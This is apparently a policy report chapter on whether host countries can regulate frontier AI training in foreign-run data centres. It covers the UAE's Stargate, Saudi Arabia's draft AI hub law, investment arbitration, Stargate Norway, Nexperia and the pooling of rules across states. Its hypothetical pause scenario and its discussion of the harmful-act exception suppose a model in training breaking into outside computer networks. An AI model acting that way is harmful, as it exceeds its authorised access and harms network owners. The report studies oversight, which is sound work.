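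The government could also take less drastic measures, such as requiring notice of large training runs, inspecting the site or restricting exports of model weights. If the companies did not comply, it could refuse permission for later phases. Some of the records it would need may already exist. Morgan Lewis reports that some Emirati companies have developed compliance systems to meet American requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and the diversion of chips. An Emirati authority could demand the same records, although they would probably show more about who had access to the chips than about the models in training.

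The UAE would find it harder to seize the chips and use them itself. American export rules also cover transfers within a foreign country, so they would require a licence if the government took chips from G42 and gave them to a state-owned company that was not on the list. An Emirati ministry could receive the chips without a licence, but it would still depend on American suppliers for software, spare parts and the next generation of chips.

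A long stoppage would be expensive for the UAE. The full gigawatt would bring in nearly $2 billion a month at the Carnegie team's revenue figure, and G42 would bear part of the loss if it owned the chips and rented them out.

Emirati leaders have shown little interest in imposing safety obligations that the United States opposes. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, sees an opportunity for the country to export "intelligence" instead of energy (Abigael, 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*). That would require more computing capacity, and foreign customers would need to trust that the capacity would stay available.

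The UAE is also becoming more closely tied to OpenAI, the tenant it would have to regulate. OpenAI has signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, state investors and energy companies (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Funds in the region were reportedly discussing whether to join an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. If Emirati funds bought shares in OpenAI, a stop order in Abu Dhabi could reduce the value of the state's own investment.

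The UAE also has a security reason to avoid a dispute with the United States. Two people told Reuters that the Stargate site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war. A government that depends on the United States for its defence is unlikely to challenge the American government over a training run unless it sees a serious danger to itself.

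The UAE would have more reason to act where it and the United States agreed. If someone stole model weights from the site or gave a Chinese company secret access, the UAE would probably intervene quickly to protect its place in the American system. An order that the United States opposed would be especially risky before 6 April 2027, while G42 still needs BIS to accept it as an American company or renew its approval.

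## Agreements by which hosts limit their own powers

Governments compete for data centres, and to win one, a host may promise not to use some of its powers. It may create a digital embassy, which lets foreign law govern computing on its territory. It may also sign an investment treaty or contract, which leaves its own law in force but may require it to compensate a foreign company for changing that law. Either promise could undermine the second claim in the chain, that the host has not signed away its legal authority over training.

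### From government backups to commercial computing

Estonia pioneered the digital embassy, also called a data embassy. After large cyberattacks in 2007, it wanted its essential registers to survive if its own systems failed, and in 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to back them up in a protected facility there. According to the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), the agreement protects the premises much as it would an embassy. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

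Luxembourg gave up little, because a copy of a land register is unlikely to endanger anyone. Bahrain went further in 2018 with a general law that lets foreign law apply in designated cloud data centres. A host can pass such a law faster than it can negotiate a treaty with each guest state, but it can presumably also repeal the law more easily than it could withdraw from a treaty.

Companies and governments now offer the same protection for large-scale computing. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) reported that in January 2026 G42 was trying to sell digital embassies to foreign governments. According to EnterpriseAM's *How it works*, India and the UAE were exploring mutual data embassies as part of a partnership that also aims for 8 exaflops of compute (8 × 10^18 operations per second) and 2 gigawatts of data centres. Performing 10^26 FLOP at 8 exaflops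 would take about 145 days even at full speed, but 2 gigawatts in one place would be enough for a very large training run.

The article *Data embassies* describes the original idea of a data embassy as a bet that legal jurisdiction can replace physical control. The host still controls the doors and the electricity, so it could stop a dangerous training run inside a digital embassy, but doing so might break a treaty. If the host had given up the right to inspect the site or demand logs, it would also be less likely to notice the danger.

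### Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law

In April 2025 the Saudi communications regulator (CST) published a draft law that would create three kinds of digital embassy, or "hub" (CST, 2025). Two of them are meant for major AI and cloud companies with customers around the world. Computer Weekly reported that analysts and industry insiders expected the law to help Saudi Arabia obtain AI chips that American export controls had blocked.

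A hub is a data centre or a physically separate part of one. The table combines two law firms' summaries, Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) and Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025).

| Hub | Who uses it | What it requires | Whose law governs | Which courts decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, called the guest country | A treaty with the guest country | The guest country's | Depends on the treaty |
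| Extended | A private operator and its customers | A treaty with the guest country and an agreement with the operator | The guest country's | Depends on the treaty |
| Virtual | Customers of a provider based in Saudi Arabia | Saudi approval of the provider and the foreign state | That of the approved state where the customer is based | That state's |

The virtual hub would matter most for frontier training, because an American developer could use one without a treaty between Saudi Arabia and the United States. American courts and authorities would have exclusive jurisdiction over the developer's "customer content". According to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*, this covers the software, applications and data that a customer stores or processes in the hub. That would presumably include training code and model weights.

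American law would then determine whether the developer had to test its model. A French developer would still be subject to the EU AI Act, but the Act does not cover development before release. Saudi authorities would also help to enforce final orders from the foreign courts, according to *KSA* (O'Connell, 2025).

In an extended hub, the guest country would have to guarantee that the operator followed the applicable laws and international best practice on data protection and cybersecurity. This could help a host that cared about AI safety. For example, if Saudi Arabia negotiated a safety testing requirement into a treaty with the United States, the United States would have to guarantee that the operator met it.

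Saudi Arabia would keep some powers. O'Connell says its officials could enter a private hub only to deal with critical threats, such as a fire or a national emergency. Al Tamimi & Company reports that the rules for private hubs also apply to extended hubs unless the parties agree otherwise. In a virtual hub, Saudi authorities could "take action" if they reasonably considered that hosting or processing the content could be a harmful act against the Kingdom or any other state. A general clause also protects the Kingdom's safety, national security, diplomatic relations and sovereignty.

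A model breaking into foreign computers would fit the harmful-act exception well. A routine duty to report large training runs would be much harder to justify under it, because the duty applies before anyone has evidence of harm.

The Council of Ministers could also terminate a hub arrangement to protect safety, national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations ended. Pinsent Masons reports that the law would continue to apply for at least 120 days after termination so that customers could move their data. Al Tamimi & Company, which summarises the draft article by article, says that the 120 days would apply only to virtual hubs and that the treaty would set the period for the other two types of hub.

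In those 120 days, the 70,000-chip site in the earlier example could perform 7.3 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for more than seven training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. The harmful-act exception would presumably still apply during that time, but Saudi Arabia could not rely on termination alone to stop a run quickly.

Saudi Arabia does not appear to have adopted the law. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* describes it as a draft not yet in force, and the World Economic Forum still called it a draft in May 2026. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) also omits it from a July list of new Saudi rules on AI and data.

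That list includes a Responsible AI Policy, on which the Saudi authorities consulted the public from April to June. It would introduce risk categories, registration of AI systems and audits for both private companies and government bodies. The hub law could exempt some of the Kingdom's largest AI projects from these obligations, unless the final texts settle whether the law or the policy takes priority.

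### Access, audits and safety tests in a digital embassy

The World Economic Forum's paper, produced with the consultancy Bain & Company, proposes a framework for negotiating digital embassies. Much of the framework protects the guest against the host. An agreement would strictly define when the host could request access or data, and would require every request to be logged. An independent body, such as a joint commission of the two countries, would regularly review monitoring data, audit results and important changes. The agreement would also provide for independent audits and AI safety evaluations suited to the sensitivity of the work, with published summaries of the findings.

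A host could use this framework to keep some oversight of training. With a seat on the joint commission, it could track how many chips a tenant used without sending inspectors into the data centre. However, the proposed commission only reviews information, so the host would have to negotiate a further power to demand a test or halt a run. The Forum also wants agreements to permit end-to-end encryption for which no intermediary holds the keys. The host would then need the developer's help to find out what the chips were computing.

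### What a foreign investor can claim

A host that never creates a digital embassy may still have made binding promises to foreign investors. More than 2,600 international investment agreements are in force, most of them between two countries. They usually let a company from one country bring a claim against the other country before an international tribunal, a procedure called investor-state arbitration.

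Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout* presents the investor's side. The law firm wrote it for companies and lenders that might bring such claims, so the firm has a commercial interest in taking them seriously. The memorandum describes data centres as unusually exposed to government policy changes, because investors commit large sums to a fixed site and expect stable rules for ten or twenty years.

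Two protections would be especially relevant to a safety rule. Fair and equitable treatment generally requires the state to act openly and not arbitrarily, and to respect expectations it created through specific promises. The rule against indirect expropriation requires compensation when a measure destroys most of an investment's value, even though the investor keeps the property. For example, after local protests, Peru revoked a decree that a silver project depended on, and the tribunal in *Bear Creek v. Peru* treated this as indirect expropriation.

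A stabilisation clause, usually part of a contract between the company and the state, gives an investor a more definite promise. The strictest form exempts the project from later changes in the law. A milder form lets new laws apply but obliges the state to compensate the investor for any resulting losses. A strict clause signed today would be a particular problem for AI safety, because it would freeze the law that applies to the project before most countries have any rules on frontier training.

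Even without such a clause, specific promises can strengthen an investor's claim. Spain attracted an estimated €13 billion of foreign investment in renewable energy with guaranteed prices, then cut the payments after 2010. It has since faced more than fifty claims, and investors have won most of the awards. Quinn Emanuel notes that tribunals were more willing to side with Spain when investors had relied only on general legislation, and that investors with individual assurances recovered money. The firm advises clients to keep minutes of meetings and letters from officials as evidence of them. A minister's promise of a stable environment could therefore help a data centre company bring a claim against the state.

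Tribunals normally award money rather than order a state to reverse its decision. A host bound by an investment treaty can therefore still stop a training run, but may have to pay for doing so. The threat is credible because most states pay. A study by ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, found that in about 90 percent of its damages awards with a known outcome, the state paid voluntarily or the parties settled. Spain is an exception and has left at least $1.3 billion unpaid.

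### Treaties that cover the UAE and Norway

Britain and the UAE signed an investment treaty in 1992, so a British company with a data centre in Abu Dhabi could probably bring a claim under it. The United States appears to have no comparable treaty with the UAE, and neither the United States nor Britain appears to have one with Norway. Norway never ratified the Energy Charter Treaty, on which investors based their claims against Spain.

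An American company might still find protection in the UAE by investing through a British subsidiary, if that subsidiary qualified as a British investor under the treaty. Quinn Emanuel warns that a tribunal may reject a claim if the company reorganised after it could foresee the dispute. Emirati companies such as G42, which is involved in Stargate UAE, generally cannot use an investment treaty against their own government.

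In Narvik, Nscale and Microsoft would have to rely mainly on Norwegian law. The constitution requires full compensation when the state takes property, but Norwegian courts generally do not award compensation for rules that only restrict how an owner uses it. The European Convention on Human Rights gives companies some further protection. Norway also has older investment treaties with other countries, and a Latvian fishing company used one to claim compensation after Norway excluded it from catching snow crab. A tribunal rejected the claim in 2023.

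### A pause in training after two years

Suppose a British company owns a 200-megawatt data centre in the UAE and rents it to an American AI developer. Two years after the site opens, a model in training breaks into outside computer networks. The UAE government orders every frontier developer in the country to pause training for three months, but lets them keep serving customers.

The British owner could argue that the government had approved the site for AI training and encouraged it to invest on that basis. It would say that the order was arbitrary, since the model had harmed nobody, and that the state should have asked for extra security before stopping the work. Based on the Carnegie team's revenue figure, the site would bring in nearly $1.2 billion over three months.

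The owner's actual loss would be much smaller. If it could rent out the chips for inference at 80 percent of the usual price, it would lose about $240 million in revenue. If the developer had to pay the full rent during the pause, the owner might lose nothing. The developer would then bear the cost, but as an American company it would probably have no treaty claim of its own.

Indirect expropriation would be a weak argument for the owner, because three months is only about 2 percent of the twelve years the Carnegie model covers. The owner would do better to argue that the state had treated it unfairly.

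The government would reply that it had a duty to protect the public and had applied the same rule to everyone. Tribunals have accepted similar arguments. *Methanex v. United States* (2005) concerned a Californian ban on a petrol additive. The tribunal held that a non-discriminatory rule, adopted for a public purpose and through a fair process, is not expropriation unless the state has specifically promised the investor not to adopt it. In 2016 another tribunal rejected a claim by the tobacco company Philip Morris over Uruguay's health warnings and packaging rules.

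Many modern treaties also contain exceptions for national security or public order. Some let the state decide whether a measure is necessary, while others let a tribunal review that decision. An older treaty may contain no such exception, although a tribunal could still recognise the state's right to regulate. Sweden excluded Huawei's equipment from its 5G network auction on security grounds, and Huawei's pending claim over the exclusion may show how closely a tribunal will examine a government's security reasons.

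The claim would be much stronger if the government stopped the American developer but let Abu Dhabi's own AI laboratories continue similar work. A neutrally worded rule could also look discriminatory if only foreign companies were large enough to fall under it. The government would then need to show that the size or abilities of their models justified the difference in treatment.

A host could not rely on scientific uncertainty alone to defend a pause on AI training indefinitely. In *Windstream v. Canada*, Ontario halted offshore wind development, saying the science was uncertain, even though the investor already had a contract to sell electricity. The tribunal awarded the investor C$25.2 million and criticised the government for doing little to resolve the uncertainty and for leaving the investor in legal limbo. A host that paused AI training would therefore need to investigate the danger,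 say what would allow work to resume and keep the investor informed.

On these facts, the host would probably win. It could cite a specific incident, applied the order to everyone and set an end date. It would probably lose if it had promised in a stabilisation clause not to introduce new safety rules, or if it kept extending the pause without new evidence. A permanent ban could be far more expensive. After Germany brought forward the closure of its nuclear power stations, the Swedish energy company Vattenfall claimed €4.3 billion and settled for €1.425 billion.

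### Clauses that preserve the power to act

A host could avoid much of this dispute by writing its safety powers into the documents before construction, although its bargaining power is weaker then than after the company has installed its equipment. The following terms would help:

- The permit and the investment contract require notice of large training runs, safety testing, incident reports, access for inspectors and compliance with stop orders. They also warn that the host may tighten these rules as models become more capable.
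- Any stabilisation clause excludes AI safety and national security. The host can still promise stable taxes or electricity prices.
- A stop order lasts for a fixed period, such as 14 days. The host can extend it only by giving reasons, and the company can challenge it in court.
- The contract settles who pays for a pause. For example, the company might bear its own losses for the first month, after which a formula would limit what the state owed.
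- In a digital embassy, foreign law governs customers' data but the host's safety law governs frontier training. Stop orders take effect at once, while any transition period after termination applies only to moving data.

The operator also has to pass the safety obligations on to its tenants, because an American developer that did not sign the investment contract could otherwise object to a test or inspection.

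A contract with the operator might still not prevent claims by others. Quinn Emanuel points out that shareholders, lenders and bondholders may each have their own treaty rights. The host should therefore put the main obligations in public legislation and in the site's permit before anyone invests, so that a bank could not plausibly say it had expected training to remain unregulated. An express safety exception in the investment treaty would give firmer protection, but the investor's home government would have to agree to it.

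## What a host risks by acting alone: Stargate Norway and Nexperia

Even with well-drafted permits and contracts, a host can lose its influence over training if the company goes elsewhere or the company's home state retaliates. Stargate Norway's expected tenant left before signing anything, which shows how easily a developer can change its plans. After the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, in autumn 2025, China retaliated by restricting exports from the company's Chinese sites.

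### When a company accepts a rule

A company that faces a new safety rule can comply with it or take its work elsewhere. Complying costs no more than leaving if:

cost of complying ≤ cost of moving + extra cost of the best site elsewhere

The cost of complying includes staff, tests, delays and the losses the company expects from stop orders. The cost of moving is the cost of replacing whatever the company would have to replace, plus the revenue it would lose in the meantime. The extra cost of the best site elsewhere is that site's lasting disadvantage, such as more expensive electricity.

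Suppose an American company plans a 200-megawatt site where it will own the building and the chips and train its own models. Using the Carnegie team's American figures, the site would be worth about $20 billion over twelve years. If the next-best site is worth 2 percent less, choosing it would cost the company $400 million. Before construction the company has almost nothing to move, so it would accept a rule that cost up to that amount, or about one month's revenue. If it expected stop orders to close the site for more than a month in total over the twelve years, it would build elsewhere.

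The company has much more to lose once the site is running. Based on Epoch's cost estimate for Stargate UAE, 200 megawatts would cost about $7.6 billion. Roughly a fifth of that, or $1.5 billion, is for the building, power supply and cooling, which the company would have to pay for again if it moved. If moving the chips took four months, it would also lose about $1.6 billion in revenue. With the $400 million included, the company would accept a rule that cost it up to $3.5 billion, almost nine times as much as before construction.

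Companies can foresee this, so before they build they consider the rules a host might add later as well as its current ones. This is one reason they ask for stabilisation clauses. A host that often changes its rules abruptly may lose projects even if its current rules are mild.

But a company can avoid a rule on training without moving any chips. If it also has a large site in Virginia, it can train there and use its Norwegian chips to serve the Virginia site's customers. The company would lose little by switching, because most users would hardly notice the extra delay. Norway would keep the data centre and the tax revenue but would have no training left to regulate.

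The swap works only if the other site is large enough for the training run. The biggest American companies would often have such a site, since the largest known ones are in the United States. A developer that rents all its capacity in one country has much less choice. A host could also make safety obligations a condition of using its data centres for any purpose, including inference. The company could then avoid the obligations only by leaving altogether, and the $3.5 billion limit would apply again.

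### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon described this shift in bargaining power in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) and called it the obsolescing bargain. A government that wants a foreign company to open a mine, for example, first has to offer generous terms, because the company has the money and expertise and does not know whether the mine will be profitable. Once the mine is profitable, that risk is gone, and the company cannot move the mine. The government can then demand higher taxes or stricter conditions, and the company will usually stay.

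A data centre only partly fits this pattern. The building and its grid connection cannot move, but the chips need replacing every few years. If the company in the example replaces them every five years, it would spend about $6.1 billion each time at today's prices, four times the combined cost of the building, power supply and cooling. The company could order the next set for a site in another country and keep the old chips running until the new site was ready. It would lose no revenue, so the cost of moving would fall to $1.5 billion.

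| Situation | Cost of moving | Most expensive rule the company would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Before construction | Almost nothing | $0.4 billion |
| Soon after the chips arrive | $3.1 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Just before the company replaces the chips | $1.5 billion | $1.9 billion |
| The company can move the training alone to another of its sites | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

For simplicity, the first three rows use the same $0.4 billion disadvantage for the next-best site. The exact amounts matter less than the pattern, which is that the host's bargaining power rises when the chips arrive and falls as they age.

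The chip supplier regains leverage each time the data centre's chips are replaced. Nvidia can sell the new chips to someone else, and the US government can delay or refuse any export licence they need. A host would therefore do best to tighten its rules soon after new chips arrive, while the company would do best to ask for concessions before ordering them. The company could also replace a fifth of its chips every year so that it always had a new order to bargain with.

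The host's influence over frontier training would decline even sooner. If the record for computing capacity at a single site keeps doubling every seven months, a site that matched the record when it opened would have about 9 percent of the record two years later (1/2^(24/7)). Its chips would still earn money, but companies would probably do their largest training runs elsewhere. To keep those runs, the host would have to attract repeated expansions, and the company could choose to build each one in another country instead.

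### The comparison with oil

Governments and foreign companies fought over similar bargains in the oil industry. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares American and British oil companies in the twentieth-century Middle East with today's "sovereign AI" projects, which technology companies sell to governments as a way for a country to control its own AI.

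The oil companies obtained concessions, contracts that gave them exclusive rights over land and so weakened governments' control of their own territory. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company responded to disputes over its profits with complicated formulas for calculating the government's royalties. The formulas gave the two sides numbers to argue about, which helped to keep British control of the oil out of the negotiations. A host could make a similar mistake with a data centre if it bargained over jobs and electricity prices but not over who decides what the chips compute.

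In the 1970s, new kinds of contract replaced the concessions and gave oil-producing countries more formal control. But as Yew and colleagues explain, these countries still had limited ability to access or examine the companies' operations, so their authority could remain largely symbolic. Similarly, a government may have full legal authority over an AI data centre, or even own part of it, and still be unable to enforce a rule on training because it cannot see the job logs.

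Yew and colleagues also point out where the comparison fails. Oil companies had to go where the oil was, whereas AI companies present AI as something any country can produce. Oil companies also came to obtain a resource from the host, while AI companies offer to supply one.

Both differences weaken the host's position. Narvik's closest equivalent to an oil field is electricity that is hard to sell elsewhere. Nscale (2025) describes an area with abundant hydropower, little local demand and limited transmission capacity, which together keep prices well below the European average. Low prices are a real advantage, but a company can give them up and pay more for electricity elsewhere.

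A state that took over a data centre would have machines that steadily lose value and depend on foreign software, whereas one that took over an oil field could sell the oil on the world market. Yew and colleagues note that cloud companies can also cut off a customer's access to their services, which may hurt the host's economy far more than losing one data centre.

### Stargate Norway from plan to construction

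Nscale, Aker and OpenAI announced Stargate Norway on 31 July 2025. They aimed to install 100,000 GPUs at Kvandal, just outside Narvik, by the end of 2026, and hoped to expand the site later from 230 to 520 megawatts. Nscale and Aker would each own half.

Nscale and Aker had firmly committed only about $1 billion, for a first phase of 20 megawatts, less than a tenth of the planned capacity. They would expand as they signed contracts with customers. OpenAI said only that it welcomed the opportunity to be an initial "offtaker", or buyer of the project's output, with the option to buy more later.

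Aker became Nscale's largest shareholder in March 2026, when the two companies gave up their joint venture, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* (2026). Microsoft's April deal covers 30,000 additional Nvidia chips, starting in 2027. Bloomberg Law reports that Microsoft had already committed $6.2 billion to the site. The site therefore had one large customer when the talks with OpenAI ended without an agreement.

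OpenAI may still use the site. It told ITPro that it was going ahead with its plans in Norway and would get computing capacity there through Microsoft, as it does in other countries. OpenAI would then be a customer of Microsoft, which is a customer of Nscale. The customer records that Norway requires might name only Microsoft, so officials might not learn that OpenAI was using the machines.

Construction has continued. In September, Fenstad (2026) reported in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* that the contractor Hent had signed contracts for three buildings totalling 100 megawatts and planned to finish them in 2027. At the power per chip in the original plan, the buildings would hold about 43,000 chips. Fenstad still named OpenAI as the customer, five months after the Microsoft deal. Since even a specialist news site can be out of date about who is renting the capacity,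 a regulator should not rely on public information.

Norway's legal authority stayed the same because it depends on where the building is. A Norwegian rule on training would have applied to OpenAI under the first plan and would apply to Microsoft now. But if Norway had negotiated a voluntary promise from OpenAI, such as to admit safety evaluators, the promise would have lost most of its value in April. The original plan also included priority access for Norwegian start-ups and researchers. A host that wants such benefits to survive a change of tenant has to write them into the permit or the operator's contract.

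OpenAI had no contract in Narvik, so it had little to lose by leaving. There is no evidence that Norwegian rules influenced its decision. When ITPro asked whether regulation or energy prices had played a part, OpenAI declined to comment. But the case shows that the announcement of a project gives a host very little leverage over the developer it names. Norway would have had more influence over Nscale, which had committed money to the site.

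However, Nscale has other options for its next investments. Fenstad reports that Nscale has applied for a gigawatt of grid capacity in Helgeland, further south in Norway, and for 140 megawatts at a second site in Narvik municipality. It is also developing a very large gas-powered data centre in West Virginia, where it has signed a six-year, $45 billion contract with a technology company, reportedly Anthropic. Norway can influence the projects waiting for grid capacity, but if its terms became too strict, Nscale could expand in the United States instead.

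### Stargate UK

On 9 April 2026, about a week before the Microsoft deal in Norway, OpenAI told ITPro that it was pausing Stargate UK. OpenAI had planned to rent Nvidia chips from Nscale for this project too. OpenAI blamed Britain's regulatory environment and energy prices, and said the project would resume under the right conditions. ITPro cites a Bloomberg report that Google will rent the London capacity OpenAI did not take.

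OpenAI gave regulation as a reason in Britain, unlike in Norway, but this is weak evidence about safety rules. In ITPro's account, OpenAI named no particular rule. Energy prices may have mattered much more, since a large rise in them would cost a company far more than a duty to report large training runs. A company may also complain publicly about regulation in the hope that the government will relax it.

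At least one other company, Microsoft, has left an AI data centre project because of delays in getting electricity. The project was in Britain, Patrizio (2026) reported in October in *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*.

A host that loses one developer may still keep the investment if another steps in, as Microsoft did by expanding in Narvik and Google reportedly did in London. This should make hosts less afraid of a single company's threat to leave, at least while demand for computing is high. But neither Norway nor Britain required the new tenants to accept safety rules for frontier training. A rule that deterred OpenAI might have deterred Microsoft and Google too.

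### The Dutch intervention in Nexperia

Nexperia, headquartered in Nijmegen in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes basic chips for cars and consumer electronics. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch minister of economic affairs invoked the Goods Availability Act, an emergency law that the Netherlands had last used in 1952. The resulting order let the minister block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future as a European business, while normal production continued (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). The order was to last one year (Zhong, *Netherlands suspends administrative order against Nexperia*, 2025).

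According to its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the Government of the Netherlands invoked the Act because it believed that Nexperia's chief executive had improperly transferred technology, money and other assets to a foreign entity. It feared that Europe would lose access to the company's products in an emergency.

In a separate case, members of Nexperia's board went to the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes. The court suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to a trustee. The Dutch government says it had no part in either decision.

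China then imposed export controls on all of Nexperia's sites in China, which disrupted supplies to European manufacturers. Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands suspends Nexperia takeover order as China eases export curbs* (2025) observes that the case exposed manufacturers' dependence on older chips, which had received much less attention than advanced ones.

A trade deal between the United States and China provided part of the solution, as China committed to letting Nexperia's Chinese sites resume trade. Dutch officials also held talks with China. On 19 November, 50 days after making the order, the minister suspended it and called this a response to Chinese goodwill.

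In July 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, considered the dispute settled between the two governments but not yet between the companies, according to NL Times' *Netherlands tried to settle Nexperia, ASML disputes on trade visit to China* (2026). ANP's *Nexperia is op goede weg met herstel, zegt interim-topman* (2026) reported in August that Nexperia's Chinese branch was operating separately from the rest of the company. Nexperia's revenue had begun to recover, reaching $355.6 million in the second quarter, more than 18 percent above the first.

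Each side has since won rulings in its own country:

- In August a court in the Chinese city of Dongguan froze assets worth 2.14 billion yuan, or about $318 million, belonging to Nexperia and the Dutch equipment maker ITEC (China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026)).
- In November Nexperia went to court in the Netherlands to claim an estimated $2 billion in damages from Wingtech, Nexperia's Chinese branch and Zhang. A Dutch court also granted an injunction to protect its intellectual property in the European Union (Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026)).
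- On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech and its leaders not to interfere with Nexperia's business or with the officials whom the court had appointed to oversee it (Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026)).

Wingtech says that fines for breaking the November order could reach €300 million, and that the order has no legal effect in China. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the officials are looking for investors who might buy a majority or minority stake. Wingtech calls their plans expropriation, but the officials deny this.

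### How far the case applies to AI

China could put pressure on the Dutch government without a legal victory in the Netherlands because it controlled another part of the supply chain. Its export control threatened companies that had nothing to do with the dispute. The United States could do the same to a host state, for example by withholding new chips or threatening the host's other exports.

However, China's pressure achieved only part of what Wingtech wanted. The minister suspended the government's order within two months, but the court's measures remained in force, and more than a year later Wingtech had not regained control of Nexperia. It is much easier for a minister to withdraw an order in negotiations than to undo a court's decision. A host might therefore withstand pressure better if a statute set the conditions for a stop order and an independent court reviewed it. But a government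 that could not make concessions might find it harder to end a damaging trade dispute.

Nexperia also split roughly along territorial lines. The court-appointed officials say that Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and with outside manufacturers to make up for the lost supply. A conflict over a data centre could similarly leave the host in control of the building and the American companies in control of the software, the engineers and any copies of the model abroad. That would be worse for the host, which would have an idle data centre while the developer could continue training elsewhere.

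A Chinese export control was especially effective because the Dutch government wanted to secure Nexperia's production. But a host that halts a dangerous training run wants less of that activity, so the United States could not punish it by ending the activity and would have to threaten something else the host valued.

A safety rule would also be broader in scope than the Dutch order, which gave a minister power over the management of a single foreign company. Wingtech has accused the officials now overseeing Nexperia of discriminating against Chinese investors. A rule announced in advance and applied to every developer would be easier to defend, although it might cause just as much anger if nearly all the developers were American.

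The Netherlands also had powerful partners. It consulted other European governments before suspending its order, and a deal between the United States and China helped to restore supplies. A host in a dispute with the United States would have fewer powerful partners to help it.

### American threats over digital rules

President Trump threatened this kind of retaliation in a social media post on 25 August 2025. He promised substantial additional tariffs on countries with digital taxes, laws or regulations unless they removed what he called discriminatory actions. He also threatened to restrict their access to American technology and chips, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes on US tech*. The European Commission replied the next day that the European Union and its member states had a sovereign right to regulate economic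 activity on their territory (Bloomberg's *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US* (2025)).

Trump's later threats were about tariffs. In June 2026 he threatened a 100 percent tariff on imports from EU countries planning new taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. In July the EU fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for the largest online platforms. Ingham's *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine* (2026) reports that Trump then announced a trade investigation of the EU and said he was considering a tariff. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) quotes him as accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies and taxpayers.

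The legal basis for such an investigation is section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States act against foreign policies that it considers unreasonable and harmful to its commerce. In November 2026, the Office of the US Trade Representative made findings against 14 economies under section 301 and proposed action against them (USTR 2026). Those cases concerned excess manufacturing capacity, not digital rules.

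The threat to restrict chips matters most to a country with AI data centres. The United States could carry it out quickly by enforcing the worldwide licence requirement that is still in its regulations. The restriction would affect a host when it next needed to expand a data centre or replace old chips.

Trump's wording in August 2025 was broad enough to cover a safety rule for frontier training. Such a rule would apply mainly to American companies, so the United States could call it discriminatory. A duty to report training runs would probably provoke less anger than an order to stop them.

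Tariffs could easily cost a host more than it gains from a data centre. Suppose a country sells $10 billion of goods a year to the United States and faces an additional tariff of 10 percent. Its exporters and their American customers would share duties of up to $1 billion a year. A 200-megawatt data centre would bring in almost $5 billion a year, but most of that would go to foreign companies and pay for foreign chips. The host would gain mainly taxes, wages and electricity sales.

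A safer model would benefit people all over the world, but the host alone would face the tariffs. If the company trained the same model in Virginia instead, the host might face those tariffs without having made anyone safer.

The European Union fined Google eleven months after the first threat of retaliation, so the threat did not stop it from enforcing its law against an American company. But the Union has a far larger market to bargain with than any single host state, and Google could not avoid the Digital Markets Act by moving its computers. Norway is outside the Union and would have to respond to American tariffs on its own.

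## How states have pooled territorial powers in shipping, fishing and data protection

If several host states adopt the same safety rule, a company cannot escape it by moving between them. The agreement gives these states less protection against American tariffs, although together they have more trade to bargain with than Norway has alone. States have already pooled territorial powers over foreign ships, fishing fleets and technology companies.

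### What a host gains from a partner

Suppose a company wants to build a data centre for training AI models, and that over its life the site would cost $10 billion in host A, $10.2 billion in host B and $10.6 billion in the United States. The three sites are otherwise equally good. Because the company has not built anything yet, it will accept a host's safety rule only if complying adds no more to its costs than choosing the best alternative site would.

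If A acts alone, its rule can cost the company at most 2, because with any higher burden B would be cheaper. If B adopts the same rule, the best alternative is the United States, and A can impose a burden of 6. In general:

highest burden = cost of the cheapest site outside the agreement − cost of the cheapest site inside it

| Who applies the rule | Cheapest site without the rule | Highest burden A can impose |
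|---|---|---|
| A | B, at 102 | 2 |
| A and B | United States, at 106 | 6 |
| A, B and ten more expensive hosts | United States, at 106 | 6 |
| A and B, but not a new host that costs 101 | New host, at 101 | 1 |

The ceiling stays at 6 as long as the United States remains outside, however many other hosts join. A single low-cost host that refuses to join can lower it much further. Members should therefore care more about whether the most attractive alternative hosts join than about how many states sign.

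The maximum burden that A and B could impose also depends on conditions in the United States. It would be 11.5 if a one-year delay there cost the company another 5.5, in line with the Carnegie team's figure of $550 million, and the other sites had no such delay.

A company that has already built in A would be harder to drive away. If moving cost it 15, A could impose a burden of 17 alone or 21 with B. Joining with B adds 4 whether or not the company has already built.

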